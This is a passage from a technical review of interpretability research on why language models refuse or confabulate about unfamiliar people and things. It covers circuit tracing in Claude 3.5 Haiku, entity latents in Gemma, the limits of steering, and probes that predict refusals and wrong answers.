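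Each of the other two prompts is a request to name one paper by a particular researcher. Haiku declined for Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher and one of the study's authors. Its "unknown name" and "can't answer" features were active, and none of the "known answer" features from the Jordan prompt were. When the researchers raised the "known answer" features to +5×, Haiku described Batson as the author of several papers but still gave no title. At +15×, it called him an American author and invented a work on business ethics, "The Batson Principle".

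When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. Haiku made this error without any intervention. Several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features from the Jordan prompt were active, though more weakly, and they inhibited the "unknown name" and "can't answer" features. When the researchers strongly inhibited the "known" features, the other two groups became more active and Haiku eventually declined to answer.

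Lindsey and colleagues attribute the error to the "known" features, which respond to Karpathy's name and switch off the default refusal even though the model can't reliably name one of his papers. Once the model starts to answer, it produces a plausible title for someone who works on deep learning. On this account, the features depend on how familiar the name is, which is an imperfect indicator of what the model knows. The researchers say it is unclear whether the mechanism reflects any deeper awareness of the model's own knowledge.

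The rest of Haiku's reply makes the example less clear. Haiku went on to attribute the ImageNet paper mainly to Alex Krizhevsky and Geoffrey Hinton, and named "Deep Visual-Semantic Alignments for Generating Image Descriptions", which Karpathy did co-author. Since the model could produce a correct title, its first answer looks more like a retrieval failure than a guess made because the knowledge was missing. A cleaner test of the misfire account would use a question about a familiar person that the model can't answer even when prompted again.

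On the Karpathy prompt, the "known answer" group was at no more than about 16 per cent of its Jordan level, while on the Batkin prompt it was at 28 per cent. If the two figures use the same scale, as they appear to, the group was more active for an invented man whom Haiku declined to discuss than for the researcher about whom it confabulated, so its activity can't be the whole explanation. Features specific to Karpathy may have added to the inhibition, as the Jordan features did for Jordan, or his name may have activated the "unknown name" features less in the first place.

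The refusal that the researchers induced is also ambiguous, because Haiku still treated Karpathy as familiar. It replied that it could not name a paper without more context, but added that he had written "numerous influential papers".

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, describes misfires as cases where Claude recognises a name but knows nothing else about the person. This doesn't fit the Karpathy example, since Haiku knew his field and one of his papers. The research paper makes the more limited claim that misfires account for at least some hallucinations. It doesn't estimate how many, and a single natural example isn't enough to do so.

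### How a default differs from two detectors

Lindsey and colleagues say that their results corroborate those of Ferrando and colleagues. They mainly add an account of what happens when the model detects nothing. A model that declined only when an unknown-entity latent fired would answer whenever that latent missed an unfamiliar name, as the Gemma latents often did with new songs. Such a miss would do less harm in a model that refuses by default, because the model would still refuse unless something inhibited the refusal.

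The two designs should therefore lead to different errors. A model without a default refusal confabulates when it fails to flag an unfamiliar name, while a model that refuses by default confabulates when a name seems familiar enough to cancel the refusal. With a default refusal, a partly known person should therefore be riskier than a completely unknown one. The model could also refuse unnecessarily to answer about people it knows well if their names fail to activate the "known" features. Researchers could test these predictions by measuring error rates on names ranging from unknown to well known, including the partly known entities that Ferrando and colleagues discarded.

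The intervention results in the two studies differ more than the general description suggests. In Gemma 2 2B, activating the unknown-entity latent had a much larger effect than activating the known-entity latent. In Haiku, activating the "known answer" features replaced an apology with a guess, while activating the "unknown name" features had almost no effect on the Jordan prompt. The Gemma unknown-entity latent may be closer in function to Haiku's "can't answer" features, which did produce refusals when activated. The studies also used different models, prompts and intervention strengths, so their results can't show whether the two models share a mechanism.

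### Looking for the circuit in other models

Outside researchers can't repeat the work on Haiku because Anthropic hasn't released the model's weights, but they can apply the method to open models. In May 2025, about two months after the Haiku study, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* announced a public library for this and a website for exploring the graphs. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath describe replications and extensions of the method by researchers at five organisations, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

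Work with these tools supports the general method more than it supports this particular circuit. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tested cross-layer transcoders on a "greater-than" task whose mechanism was already known. The transcoders found relevant features, but the resulting account differed from the known circuit. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) used the public library to study how models prepare for words they will produce later, and limited each graph to the 7,500 most influential features.

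An informal experiment posted on a discussion forum compared prompts about Batkin and Jordan in the base version of Gemma 2 2B. Some transcoder features were active for Jordan but not for Batkin. Adding these features to the Batkin prompt at twice their ordinary strength raised the probability of "basketball" from 3.4 to 12.5 per cent, making it the top prediction. At five times their ordinary strength, the probability fell to 1.6 per cent. Removing all 4,697 of these features from the Jordan prompt lowered the probability of "basketball" by about 30 percentage points, but removing the same number of random features lowered it by nearly as much.

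This experiment provides little evidence about the Haiku circuit. The added features probably included ones for basketball itself, which would raise the score of "basketball" whether or not the model had a mechanism for recognising names. A base model also hasn't been trained to decline questions, so the experiment couldn't test a default refusal or its inhibition. Its most useful result comes from the random control, which suggests that removing thousands of features at once disrupts the model generally. The Haiku study's section on names reports no comparable control with random features.

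Other chat models may not have the same default. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) asked Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba, 784 factual questions. The model answered 235 correctly, confabulated on 402 and declined 147. Every question it declined concerned events after Kazei's assumed training cutoff, and nearly all questions about such events named a year. Kazei also searched an SAE with 32,768 latents and found several associated with the wording of refusals, but no comparable latent for confabulation.

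Kazei concludes that Qwen attempts an answer by default and declines only as an exception, the reverse of Haiku. The failed search is weaker evidence for this than the pattern of refusals, because the SAE captured only about half of the variation in the activations and could have missed a signal. Kazei groups Llama 3.2 3B with Claude because it declined 97.5 per cent of the post-cutoff questions it failed to answer correctly, and suggests that post-training determines a model's default. But a high refusal rate isn't enough to identify the mechanism. Llama could refuse by default unless a familiar name inhibits the refusal, or it could just be good at detecting questions about recent events.

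## Whether models rely on the entity latents or only respond to pushing them

A weakness of the experiments on Gemma 2 and Claude 3.5 Haiku is that they changed the models' replies mainly by pushing latents or features far beyond their normal values. In October 2026, Che and Li retested the two Gemma latents at values they take on ordinary prompts and found no clear effect on how often the model declined.

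### Why a large push can mislead

Training shapes how a model's later layers respond to the states that real text produces, but doesn't guarantee how they respond to other states. For example, a later layer could contain a unit that makes apologies more likely but fires only when the unknown-entity latent reads above 50. The highest reading Che and Li recorded across 400 questions about unknown entities was 31.7, so the latent would never trigger this unit on prompts like these. The original steering raises the latent to about 118, which would trigger it. A researcher would then see a refusal and wrongly conclude that the latent normally causes refusals.

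In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) call this a pernicious divergence, in which the intervention moves the model into an unusual state that activates a hidden pathway. A divergence is harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers. They show in small constructed networks that a hidden pathway can produce exactly the behaviour a researcher predicted, so a successful prediction doesn't rule out a hidden pathway. They mention the large multiples in the Haiku study as a case where activations might diverge greatly.

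Using ordinary values reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. Suppose a model's natural states all lie within a distance of 1 from (0, 0), and two of them are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Copying the first number of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so never occurs naturally, even though each of its numbers is ordinary.

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that steering almost surely produces an internal state that no prompt can produce. A model with a limited context window accepts only finitely many prompts, so prompts can produce only finitely many points in a continuous space, and a steered state has essentially no chance of landing on one of them. But the theorem applies to tiny pushes as well as huge ones, so it doesn't distinguish informative interventions from misleading ones. Whether an intervention is informative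 depends on how far it moves the state and how the later layers respond.

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) measures how far its edits move Gemma 3's activations, compared with the ordinary variation between prompts. The edits stayed within that variation, changing the activation vector's length by no more than about 10 per cent and barely changing its direction. Editing the next token moved the activations about as far but affected the model's expressed confidence very differently, so general disruption can't explain the result.

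The original Gemma steering used a much larger push, about twice the length of the stream vector. In Kazei's experiments on Qwen, pushes in random directions had no effect on refusals when they were shorter than the stream vector. When they were longer, one of the random directions partly suppressed refusals, so the size of a push this long can matter more than its direction.

A large push can still work through a model's normal computation. In *MoRFI* (2026), the steering strengths that best restored a model's factual accuracy took latents well past the values the researchers were trying to restore. The paper suggests that later layers may correct imprecise edits and bring different disturbed states back to similar outputs. Steering beyond the natural range is therefore ambiguous evidence. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that such steering identifies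 "a control handle" on a concept, and that treating the steered direction as a variable in the model's own computation requires further assumptions.

### Three tests at ordinary values

Che and Li paired questions about known entities with questions of the same type about unknown ones. The model refuses more of the questions about unknown entities, and the difference in refusal rates is the natural contrast. They measured how much of this contrast a latent accounts for.

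In installation, they run the question about the known entity with the latent set to its value from the question about the unknown entity. In removal, they run the question about the unknown entity with the latent set to its value from the question about the known one. For downstream rescue, they first edit an earlier layer so that the model declines fewer questions about unknown entities. With that edit in place, they restore the latent at a later layer to its value before the edit and measure how much of the lost refusal returns.

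installation = (known-entity rate after the edit − unedited known-entity rate) ÷ natural contrast

removal = (unedited unknown-entity rate − unknown-entity rate after the edit) ÷ natural contrast

rescue = (rate after restoring the latent − rate under the earlier edit) ÷ (unedited unknown-entity rate − rate under the earlier edit)

For example, if a model declined 20 per cent of questions about known entities and 60 per cent of those about unknown ones, the natural contrast would be 40 percentage points. If installation raised the rate for known entities from 20 to 50 per cent, the installation fraction would be 30/40, or 0.75. If removal lowered the rate for unknown entities from 60 to 50 per cent, the removal fraction would be 10/40, or 0.25. If an earlier edit lowered the rate for unknown entities from 60 to 40 per cent and restoring the latent brought it back to 50, the rescue fraction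 would be 10/20, or 0.5.

Installing a latent tests whether it is sufficient to produce a behavior. To measure how much the model uses the latent, Che and Li take the larger of the removal and rescue effects, because either one can understate how much the model depends on it.

GPT-5.6 Terra, a language model, classified each reply as a refusal or not, without being given information about which replies came from an edited run. On 574 replies that two people had also labelled, its balanced accuracy for knowledge refusals was 0.94.

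### Steering works only outside the natural range

Che and Li replicated the original steering result. When they added the unknown-entity direction at a strength of 400, from the last token of the name to the end of the prompt, Gemma 2 2B's refusal rate on 400 questions about unknown entities rose from 33 to 79 per cent. The increase ranged from 42 percentage points for songs to 52 for movies. The latents also still separated known from unknown names on held-out entities.

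They then took 400 new questions and set the unknown-entity latent to a fixed value at the last token of the name only.

| Setting | Latent's value | Questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | Median 4.8, maximum 31.7 | 37.0% |
| Near the top of the natural range | 15.5 | 38.5% |
| Value reached by the original steering | 117.8 | 49.0% |

The value of 15.5, near the 95th percentile of the latent's ordinary activations, raised refusals by only 1.5 points (95 per cent confidence interval −1.2 to 4.2), so a large effect at that value is unlikely. The extreme value raised them by 12 points.

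The latent's encoder and decoder directions differ, so adding one unit of the decoder direction raises the latent's activation by only about 0.28. Adding 400 units therefore raises it by about 113, from the median of 4.8 to the extreme value of 117.8. Raising it from 4.8 to 15.5 takes about 38 units, less than a tenth as much.

The table also helps show where the original effect came from. Pushing the latent to about 118 at the name alone added 12 points, while pushing it from the name to the end of the prompt added 46. The comparison is approximate because the two experiments used different questions from the same pool, but it suggests that most of the original effect came from edits to the tokens after the name, or from combining those edits with the one at the name. Ferrando and colleagues' explanation, by contrast, concerns what the latent detects at the name itself.

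### Rare names for familiar things

Che and Li tested the known-entity latent with entities that have both a common and a rare name. The video game *Battlefield Play4Free*, for example, also goes by BFP4F. Across 500 pairs of names, Gemma's accuracy was 11.2 points higher when the question used the common name. The common names also produced higher values of the known-entity latent.

If that latent carried the advantage, copying its value from the common-name question into the rare-name question should improve the answers. Doing so changed accuracy by −0.2 points, with an interval from −2.0 to 1.6. Copying the entire residual stream at the same place recovered 10.6 of the 11.2 points, so the information that helped the model was available at that token, but not in this latent. The experiment measured accuracy, so it is more direct evidence about recall than about refusal.

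Che and Li also tested a refusal direction to check that ordinary values can change refusals at all. They took pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they told Gemma to answer or to refuse, and computed the difference in means. Setting the stream's component along this direction to its average for the refusal prompts raised refusals by 29 points on 100 new prompts. This confirms that the method can detect an effect, but it is weaker evidence about edits at an entity's name, because the control involved the prompt's final token and refusals that the prompt had requested.

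### Swapping values between known and unknown entities

The most direct test used 148 pairs of questions. Gemma declined 45 questions about known entities (30.4 per cent) and 86 about unknown ones (58.1 per cent), a natural contrast of 27.7 points. Che and Li ran installation and removal with each latent. For comparison, they also tested a difference-in-means direction between known and unknown entities in Gemma, a similar direction in Llama 3.1 8B, and a set of SAE latents for grammatical agreement in Pythia-70M, a very small model.

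| Representation | Natural contrast | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, unknown-entity latent | 27.7 points | 0.12 | 0.07 | Not run |
| Gemma, known-entity latent | 27.7 points | 0.05 | 0.20 | Not run |
| Gemma, difference in means | 27.7 points | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Llama, difference in means | 44.8 points | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Pythia, 147 agreement latents | 7.32 logits | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

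When Che and Li installed the unknown-entity latent's value, Gemma switched from answering to declining on 13 questions and from declining to answering on 8. The net change is 5 questions out of 148, or 3.4 points, which is 0.122 of the 27.7-point contrast. With so many switches in both directions, this net change could easily be noise. All four intervals for the two latents include zero, although the one for removal with the known-entity latent only just reaches it.

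The same intervals are also consistent with larger effects. The interval for installing the unknown-entity latent's value runs from −0.10 to 0.34, and the one for removal with the known-entity latent reaches 0.39, so from these pairs alone, either latent might account for a third of the contrast. The experiment with fixed values makes a large effect less likely for the unknown-entity latent. Moving it from its median to 15.5 probably added no more than about 4 points, even though that change is more than twice the average difference of 4.6 between known and unknown entities. But that experiment used only questions about unknown entities, and the latent might matter more for known ones.

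The weak results are unlikely to be due to edits that were too small. The unknown-entity latent's activation rises by only about 0.28 for each unit of its direction added, so Che and Li added about 3.5 units for every unit of change they wanted in the activation. The SAE's own reconstruction would add only one unit for the same change.

### Other directions carry more of the difference

Testing the difference-in-means directions shows whether the problem lies with the idea of a familiarity signal or only with these two latents. Che and Li computed the directions on separate entities at layer 15, on the last token of the name, then swapped the residual stream's component along each direction between paired questions.

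In Gemma, removal lowered refusals about unknown entities from 86 to 61, which closed 61 per cent of the gap between unknown and known entities. Installation raised refusals about known entities only from 45 to 56. Llama showed the opposite pattern on 400 pairs. Installation raised its refusals about known entities from 120 to 280, close to the 299 for unknown entities, while removal lowered the 299 only to 287.

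This would happen if Llama had several signals that were each enough to make it decline, while Gemma needed several together. The rescue results fit this account for Gemma but not for Llama. The earlier edit reduced Llama's refusals from 299 to 249, and restoring the direction brought back only 13 of the 50 lost refusals. If this direction were enough by itself, restoring it should have brought back nearly all of them. Che and Li suggest that compensation by later components may explain Llama's small removal effect and the weak rescues in both models.

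These results show that an edit at the name's last token, using ordinary values, can substantially change how often a model declines to answer. In Gemma, removing the direction had about eight times the effect of removing the unknown-entity latent at the same layer and token, on the same questions. The results don't establish that the directions represent familiarity, because the known and unknown groups may also differ in other ways, such as how common the words in the names are.

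### A set of latents that passes

Che and Li's tests succeeded on latents for subject-verb agreement, where a model should prefer "is" after "The nurse" and "are" after "The nurses". Other researchers had labelled the SAE latents that mediate this choice in Pythia-70M. Che and Li treated 147 of them, spread over six places in the model, as one set and tested it on 232 pairs with nouns not used in the labelling. Installing and removing the set each accounted for about 95 per cent of the difference between the scores of the singular and plural verbs. Restoring the latents after an earlier edit reversed 88 per cent of that edit's effect.

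As a control, they edited random sets of latents, matched in number and firing frequency. These edits changed the verb scores by at most 0.65 logits, compared with a natural contrast of 7.32. The edits to the agreement set were only about twice as large as the random ones, so size alone can't explain the difference in effect.

The comparison with the entity latents is uneven because a set of 147 latents has far more chances to carry a difference than a single latent does. Two sentences that differ only in whether one noun is singular or plural are also better matched than questions about two different people. The result shows that SAE latents can pass the tests as a group, but not how well a single latent should do.

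The results for the agreement latents also depend on how a researcher writes values into the model. The figures above come from adding each latent's direction in proportion to the desired change. Because the directions overlap, the SAE then computes slightly different values from the ones requested. Che and Li tried a second method that adjusts the residual stream until the SAE computes the requested values almost exactly. Installation fell from 0.95 to 0.80 and rescue from 0.88 to 0.56, while removal stayed about the same. The model's later layers take the residual stream as input, not the SAE's values, so matching those values more exactly can make the edit to the model less faithful.

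### What the weak results rule out

An edit at one layer and token can miss most of a direction's effect. Che and Li lowered refusals by 6 points when they removed their refusal direction at one layer and token, but by 45 when they ablated it at every layer and token. The same could be true of the entity latents. Ferrando and colleagues lowered refusals with a weight edit that also acted at every layer and token. Che and Li do not report repeating that experiment, which remains the best evidence that the model uses the entity direction somewhere.

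Che and Li also didn't run downstream rescue on either latent. The removal fractions of 0.07 and 0.20 are therefore uncertain minimum estimates of how much the model relies on the latents.

A single latent may also be one fragment of a larger representation. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the personas that models adopt, uses steering instead of ablation for this reason. In a preliminary check, ablating one latent rarely changed a behaviour known to be tied to it, which the researchers attribute partly to models recovering the same information from other tokens. The paper also acknowledges that steering takes the model outside its normal distribution, so this method is open to the natural-range objection.

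How easily a model compensates for an ablated latent also seems to depend on the SAE. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) ablated latents that respond to a single word. This lowered the model's score for the word in 178 of the 208 combinations of model, SAE and layer they tested. But with one family of SAEs for Llama, the word's rank recovered to within twice its earlier value 96 to 98 per cent of the time. Latents from *Gemma Scope*, the collection that contains the two entity latents, were harder to replace. Redundancy is therefore a somewhat less convincing defence of the entity latents, although a detector for one word is much simpler than a detector for unfamiliar names.

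By the best estimate, the unknown-entity latent's ordinary values at the name produce about an eighth of the difference in refusals between known and unknown entities, and the true figure could be zero. That is too little to explain why Gemma declined to answer about Wilson Brown. The near-total refusal rate under steering is therefore not evidence that the latent has a similarly strong influence on ordinary prompts, which undermines one step in the original argument.

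The rest of the original account is better supported. The latents do track whether Gemma knows an entity, and removing the difference-in-means direction shows that Gemma's refusals depend on information at the name. Che and Li did not test the proposal that the latents reduce attention to unfamiliar names. The original evidence for that proposal came from smaller pushes than those used in the refusal experiments.

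### Steering one latent and ablating 200 in a larger model

In the 2026 ICML workshop paper *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, Vicentino looked for the same kind of latent in Qwen3.6-27B, a reasoning model more than ten times the size of Gemma 2 2B. The best latent separated known from unknown entities with an AUROC of 0.814, compared with 0.887 for a linear probe and 0.859 for a difference-in-means direction. The intervals for the latent (0.731 to 0.898) and the linear probe (0.823 to 0.941) overlap, and Vicentino treats the methods as statistically indistinguishable. In his view, the SAE adds interpretability but does not improve classification.

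Steering with that latent did not improve refusal calibration, which is how well the model's refusals match what it doesn't know. *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026) reports a similar failure for a different measure, the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Ablating each of 300 SAE latents separately changed this gap by about 0.01 percentage points on average. Steering with the most influential 50 to 300 of them together did not help either, and often widened the gap and lowered accuracy.

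Vicentino did get a strong effect by ablating 200 latents at once, about 0.3 per cent of the SAE's dictionary. The effect was four to eight standard deviations away from that of ablating 200 random latents. On that statistic alone, he might have concluded that he had found the mechanism that matches refusals to knowledge. He then had Claude check whether the answers were correct:

| Questions about known entities | Before ablation | After ablation |
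|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 62% | 77% |
| Correct answers | 8% | 0% |
| Other replies (remainder) | 30% | 23% |

The ablation made the model confabulate more. Wrong answers rose by 15 points, while correct answers fell by 8 and replies that were neither right nor wrong, which presumably include refusals, fell by 7. Vicentino concludes that the latents belong to a circuit that induces hallucination.

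The figures also fit the simpler explanation that removing these latents damages the model's recall. Correct answers disappeared completely, and a change in willingness to answer would not by itself cause that. The comparison with random latents doesn't settle this, because most latents in a sparse dictionary are inactive on any one prompt, and removing an inactive latent changes nothing. A stricter comparison would use random latents that fire as often as the chosen ones, as the agreement experiment did. The model also answered only 8 per cent of these questions correctly before the ablation, so it was mostly wrong even about "known" entities.

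## Latents for uncertainty and for wrong answers

The entity latents respond to names, but a model can recognise a name and still get a fact about the entity wrong. A latent could be used to predict confabulation only if it activated differently before wrong answers than before right ones. Several research groups have looked for such a latent, mostly in the residual stream just before the reply begins.

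### A latent for undisclosed facts

Ferrando and colleagues searched Gemma 2B IT, the chat version of the first-generation Gemma 2B. They removed every question the model declined, so that only right and wrong answers remained, and read the stream at a token in the marker that opens the model's turn. Their score for the entity latents had counted only whether a latent fired. This time they compared how strongly it fired, using a t-statistic:

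t = (mean on right answers − mean on wrong answers) ÷ √(variance on right answers ÷ number of right answers + variance on wrong answers ÷ number of wrong answers)

Ferrando and colleagues again chose the latent with the best worst-case score across entity types, leaving out basketball players because the model declined to answer nearly all questions about them. They call the chosen latent, at layer 13 of 18, the "unknown" latent. It separated right from wrong answers on held-out questions with an AUROC of 0.732. In web text, it activates on passages about a fire whose cause is still under investigation, a game whose platforms are "TBA", and a patient whose condition the hospital did not disclose.

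A high t-statistic alone would not have shown that the latent was a good predictor, because the statistic grows with the number of questions. If a latent's average differed by a tenth of a standard deviation between two groups of 5,000 answers, t would be 5, far beyond chance, but the AUROC would be only 0.53. If the activations follow bell curves, an AUROC of 0.732 corresponds to a gap of nearly 0.9 standard deviations, which is a real difference but leaves a lot of overlap between the groups.

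Ferrando and colleagues report no steering or ablation of this latent, so the evidence supports only an association. The latent might also be responding to the type of question. Questions about obscure films probably look different from questions about famous ones, and any classifier that detected the difference would predict errors without information about the model's knowledge.

### Separating the model's state from the question

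Many test sets combine easy questions about older events with questions about events after the model's training cutoff. The model gets most of the first kind right and most of the second kind wrong, so a probe can score well just by detecting recent dates. To address this, Kazei included older but obscure facts in ConfabQA, the 784-question benchmark he used to test Qwen3-1.7B. One question asks who won the Best Actor award at the 1968 Academy Awards. The answer, Rod Steiger, was probably in the training data, but Qwen confidently names someone else.

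| Questions | Number | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Well-known, before the cutoff | 143 | 62.2% |
| Obscure, before the cutoff | 153 | 33.3% |
| After the cutoff | 488 | 19.5% |

We can calculate from these figures how often the rule "the model will be right if the event came before the cutoff" is correct. Without the obscure questions, it is correct 76 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for always predicting failure. With them, it is correct 68 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for always predicting failure, so the date no longer helps.

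Dates are only one feature of a question, so Kazei also trained classifiers without the model's activations. They used the question's words, length, subject area and difficulty category, and any year it mentioned. He credits a probe only with the margin by which it beats the best of these classifiers.

| What the probe predicts in Qwen | Best prompt-only classifier | Probe | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
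| Right answer, all questions | 80.0% | 82.4% | +2.4 |
| Right answer, before the cutoff | 81.8% | 84.8% | +3.0 |
| Right answer, obscure questions | 83.0% | 80.5% | −2.5 |
| Refusal or wrong answer, all questions | 82.0% | 89.4% | +7.4 |
| Refusal or wrong answer, after the cutoff | 77.4% | 87.0% | +9.6 |

The margins for right answers are within the noise, while those for refusals are about four times the spread between test folds. In Gemma 2 2B, the refusal probe beat the best prompt-only classifier by an even larger margin, 16.3 points. In Llama 3.2 3B, the margin was only 2.2 points and could be noise. Kazei argues that the model itself determines whether it refuses, so its last layers must encode that decision, whereas the truth of an answer depends on the world and the model need not represent it at all.

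The contrast in the table is less secure than it looks, because Qwen graded its own answers. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro regraded them with web search and agreed on 87 per cent. With Gemini's labels, the refusal probe's margin over a classifier based on word frequencies fell from 7.7 to 3.9 points, while the margin of the probe for right answers rose from 6.0 to 9.8, reversing the order of the two signals. The margin for right answers is overstated, however, because word frequencies are not the strongest baseline for them.

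### What the refusal direction is made of

The refusal probe's weights define a direction in the stream. When Kazei passed that direction through Qwen's output layer, the ten highest-scoring tokens were all forms of "as". Qwen opens nearly all its refusals with a phrase like "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023".

He then broke the direction down using an SAE trained on the stream after Qwen's last layer. He ranked the latents by how strongly the encoder responded to the direction, how closely each latent's direction matched it, and how much its activation differed between refusals and wrong answers. The high-ranking latents mostly correspond to the tone of a refusal.

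| Latent | Wording it is associated with | Fires on refusals | Fires on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2191 | The opening word "As" | 100% | 49% |
| 17077 | Formal words such as "hereby" and "respectfully" | 97% | 40% |
| 4314 | Hedges about the present moment | 82% | 12% |

Latent 2191 was the only one in the top eight on all three rankings. Another latent, associated with apologies, fires on 97 per cent of refusals even though Qwen doesn't apologise in them. In 60 attempts, steering with it never produced a reply that began with "Sorry" or "Oops".

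On 30 questions that Qwen had answered wrongly, steering strongly enough with latent 2191 made a refusal opening the most likely first token every time, but only about 30 per cent of the full replies were refusals. When asked who directed the film *Emilia Pérez*, Qwen had originally named Luis Llosa, which is wrong. Steering along the probe's direction made it begin "As of 2024" and then name Miguel Ángel Martínez, which is also wrong.

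Kazei got much the same result without changing the activations. When he forced the reply to begin with "As", 37 per cent of replies were refusals, and when he forced "No", 27 per cent were. With 30 questions each, these rates are too uncertain to tell apart. He takes the match between the two methods as a sign that pushing the activations works entirely through the first word.

The experiment edits the residual stream after the last layer, at the last token of the prompt. Only the computation that picks the first word of the response uses that vector, so the edit can directly affect only that word. The experiment therefore shows that latent 2191 helps produce "As". It can't show what caused the refusal, because that must happen earlier in the model.

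The edits to Gemma 2 2B are more informative about the decision because Kazei made them at layer 19 of 26, so later layers could still process the change. Adding a vector shorter than the residual stream vector turned 30 to 40 per cent of wrong answers into refusals, compared with 3 to 20 per cent for random directions.

He also pushed Qwen away from refusing, using a vector 1.2 times as long as the stream vector. This turned 77 per cent of refusals into wrong answers and almost none into right ones, while 93 per cent of previously right answers stayed right. Evidently, Qwen had not been refusing questions that it could answer correctly.

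### Three directions with the same effect

Kazei compared the directions of the probe and latent 2191 with a third direction, which he found by training a vector to make refusal openings as likely as possible. The table shows how often a push along each direction produced a refusal opening on 201 wrong answers. Push lengths are fractions of the stream vector's average length, which is about 1,640.

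| Length of push | Probe | Latent 2191 | Trained directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 22% | 40% | 54% |
| 0.30 | 35% | 91% | 100% |
| 0.91 | 92% | 100% | 100% |

The three directions are between 50 and 81 degrees apart. They can still have the same effect because any direction that raises the score of "As" far enough above the scores of other tokens will make it the first word. A direction that produces refusals is therefore not necessarily the one the model uses.

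A direction that predicts refusals well does not necessarily cause them reliably. Kazei refitted the probe on the residual stream before the final rescaling, where he makes his edits. The refitted probe separated refusals from wrong answers about as accurately as the original (88.9 per cent, compared with 89.4), but pushing the stream along its direction made the model open with a refusal on only 41 per cent of questions, compared with 92 per cent for the original.

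It is unclear whether latent 2191 has this effect at ordinary values. Its average activation is 268 on refusals and 93 on wrong answers. If its direction has length one, as is usual, a push of about 175 would match that difference. A push of 200 produced no refusal openings in the test on 30 questions, but a push of almost the same length produced them on 40 per cent of questions in the table, including some whose answers would have begun that way without steering.

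### The search for a confabulation latent

Kazei ran the same search for latents that fire on wrong answers and found nothing comparable to latent 2191. The latent that best separates wrong from right answers responds to words about awards. It fires on 22 per cent of wrong answers and 1 per cent of right ones, mainly because Qwen is bad at questions about who won Best Picture in obscure years. The next best latents respond to the Nobel Prize, to phrases such as "In 1968" and to the form of the question. The latents that best separate wrong answers from refusals also fire on right answers.

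This is what one would expect if Qwen answers by default, as Kazei concludes. Right and wrong answers would then come from the same process and differ only in whether Qwen recalls the fact, and no latent would have to fire when it doesn't. Qwen's token probabilities also fit this account. It gave its chosen tokens an average probability of about 0.90 in right answers and 0.86 in the rest. The average was about 0.95 when it wrongly named Theodore Roosevelt, instead of William Howard Taft, as the 27th US president.

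But Kazei searched only after the last layer, where the residual stream mostly encodes information about the next word. His probe for right answers worked best at layer 18 of 28, so a latent for missing facts could exist in the middle layers, where Gemma's entity latents are.

The results for Llama 3.2 3B are a bigger problem for any general claim. A probe on Llama's activations predicted right answers better than the best prompt-only classifier did, by 24.9 points on PopQA and 21.3 on TriviaQA, two other sets of trivia questions. Most of the margin remained when Kazei removed the refusals. Qwen's margins were 4.4 and 9.6 points, and a larger Qwen model did little better on PopQA. Kazei suspects the difference comes from Meta's training, which taught Llama to decline questions that it had tended to get wrong. He did not search a Llama SAE for a wrong-answer latent, though Llama seems the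 most likely of these models to have one.

Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, searched every layer of two larger models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, using multiple-choice exam questions. They measured uncertainty by the entropy of the probabilities the model gave the four options, and called the quarter of questions with the lowest entropy confident and the quarter with the highest entropy uncertain. Comparing uncertain right answers with confident right answers finds latents for uncertainty. Comparing confident wrong answers with confident right answers comes closest to a search for confabulation, because the model's uncertainty is about equal in both groups.

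In Llama, 255 latents passed only the second test. They predicted wrong answers at close to chance level, and suppressing them one at a time changed accuracy by an average of 0.03 percentage points. Some may not be real signals. Patel and colleagues did not correct for testing thousands of latents, and only 7.5 per cent of the 255 stayed in the category when the researchers split the questions at the median entropy instead.

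Latents that passed both tests did much better. Three of them at layer 18 predicted whether the answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.787. But the entropy of the model's own answer reaches 0.805, so these latents may mostly be measuring uncertainty already visible in the output. Suppressing 55 of the latents that passed both tests raised accuracy from 61.9 to 63.0 per cent and cut the average entropy by three quarters. Patel and colleagues describe these latents as harmful to the model's output. That description is hard to accept, because without them the model still got 37 per cent of questions wrong and was much more confident in its answers.

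Information about correctness may also be spread over many latents. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that in GPT-2, a small and old model, no single latent explained as much as 6 per cent of the variation in correctness, while linear probes explained over 35 per cent. The SAE came from layer 6 and the probes work best at layer 11, so the difference in layers may account for part of the gap.

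*HalluSAE* (2026), by contrast, claims that individual latents correspond to specific kinds of hallucination, such as shifted numbers and confused entities. In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026), Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues applied an adapted version of HalluSAE's method to multiple-choice questions in two small Gemma 3 models. The selected latents predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.775, but random sets of active latents reached 0.761.

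They also checked whether each latent depended on the answer's letter, the prompt template, the order of the options or the topic. A latent failed if it ranked in the top fifth on any of these four measures. This test is strict, and 59 per cent of latents would fail it by chance if the measures were independent. Of the latents the adapted method selected, however, 95.5 per cent failed.

Nourbakhsh and colleagues then edited their own latents that had passed the check. Editing these at the question and the answer options corrected 0.19 per cent of wrong answers, compared with 0.06 per cent for random latents. The difference is statistically reliable, but editing a mechanism behind wrong answers should correct many more of them.

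### A confabulation direction without an SAE

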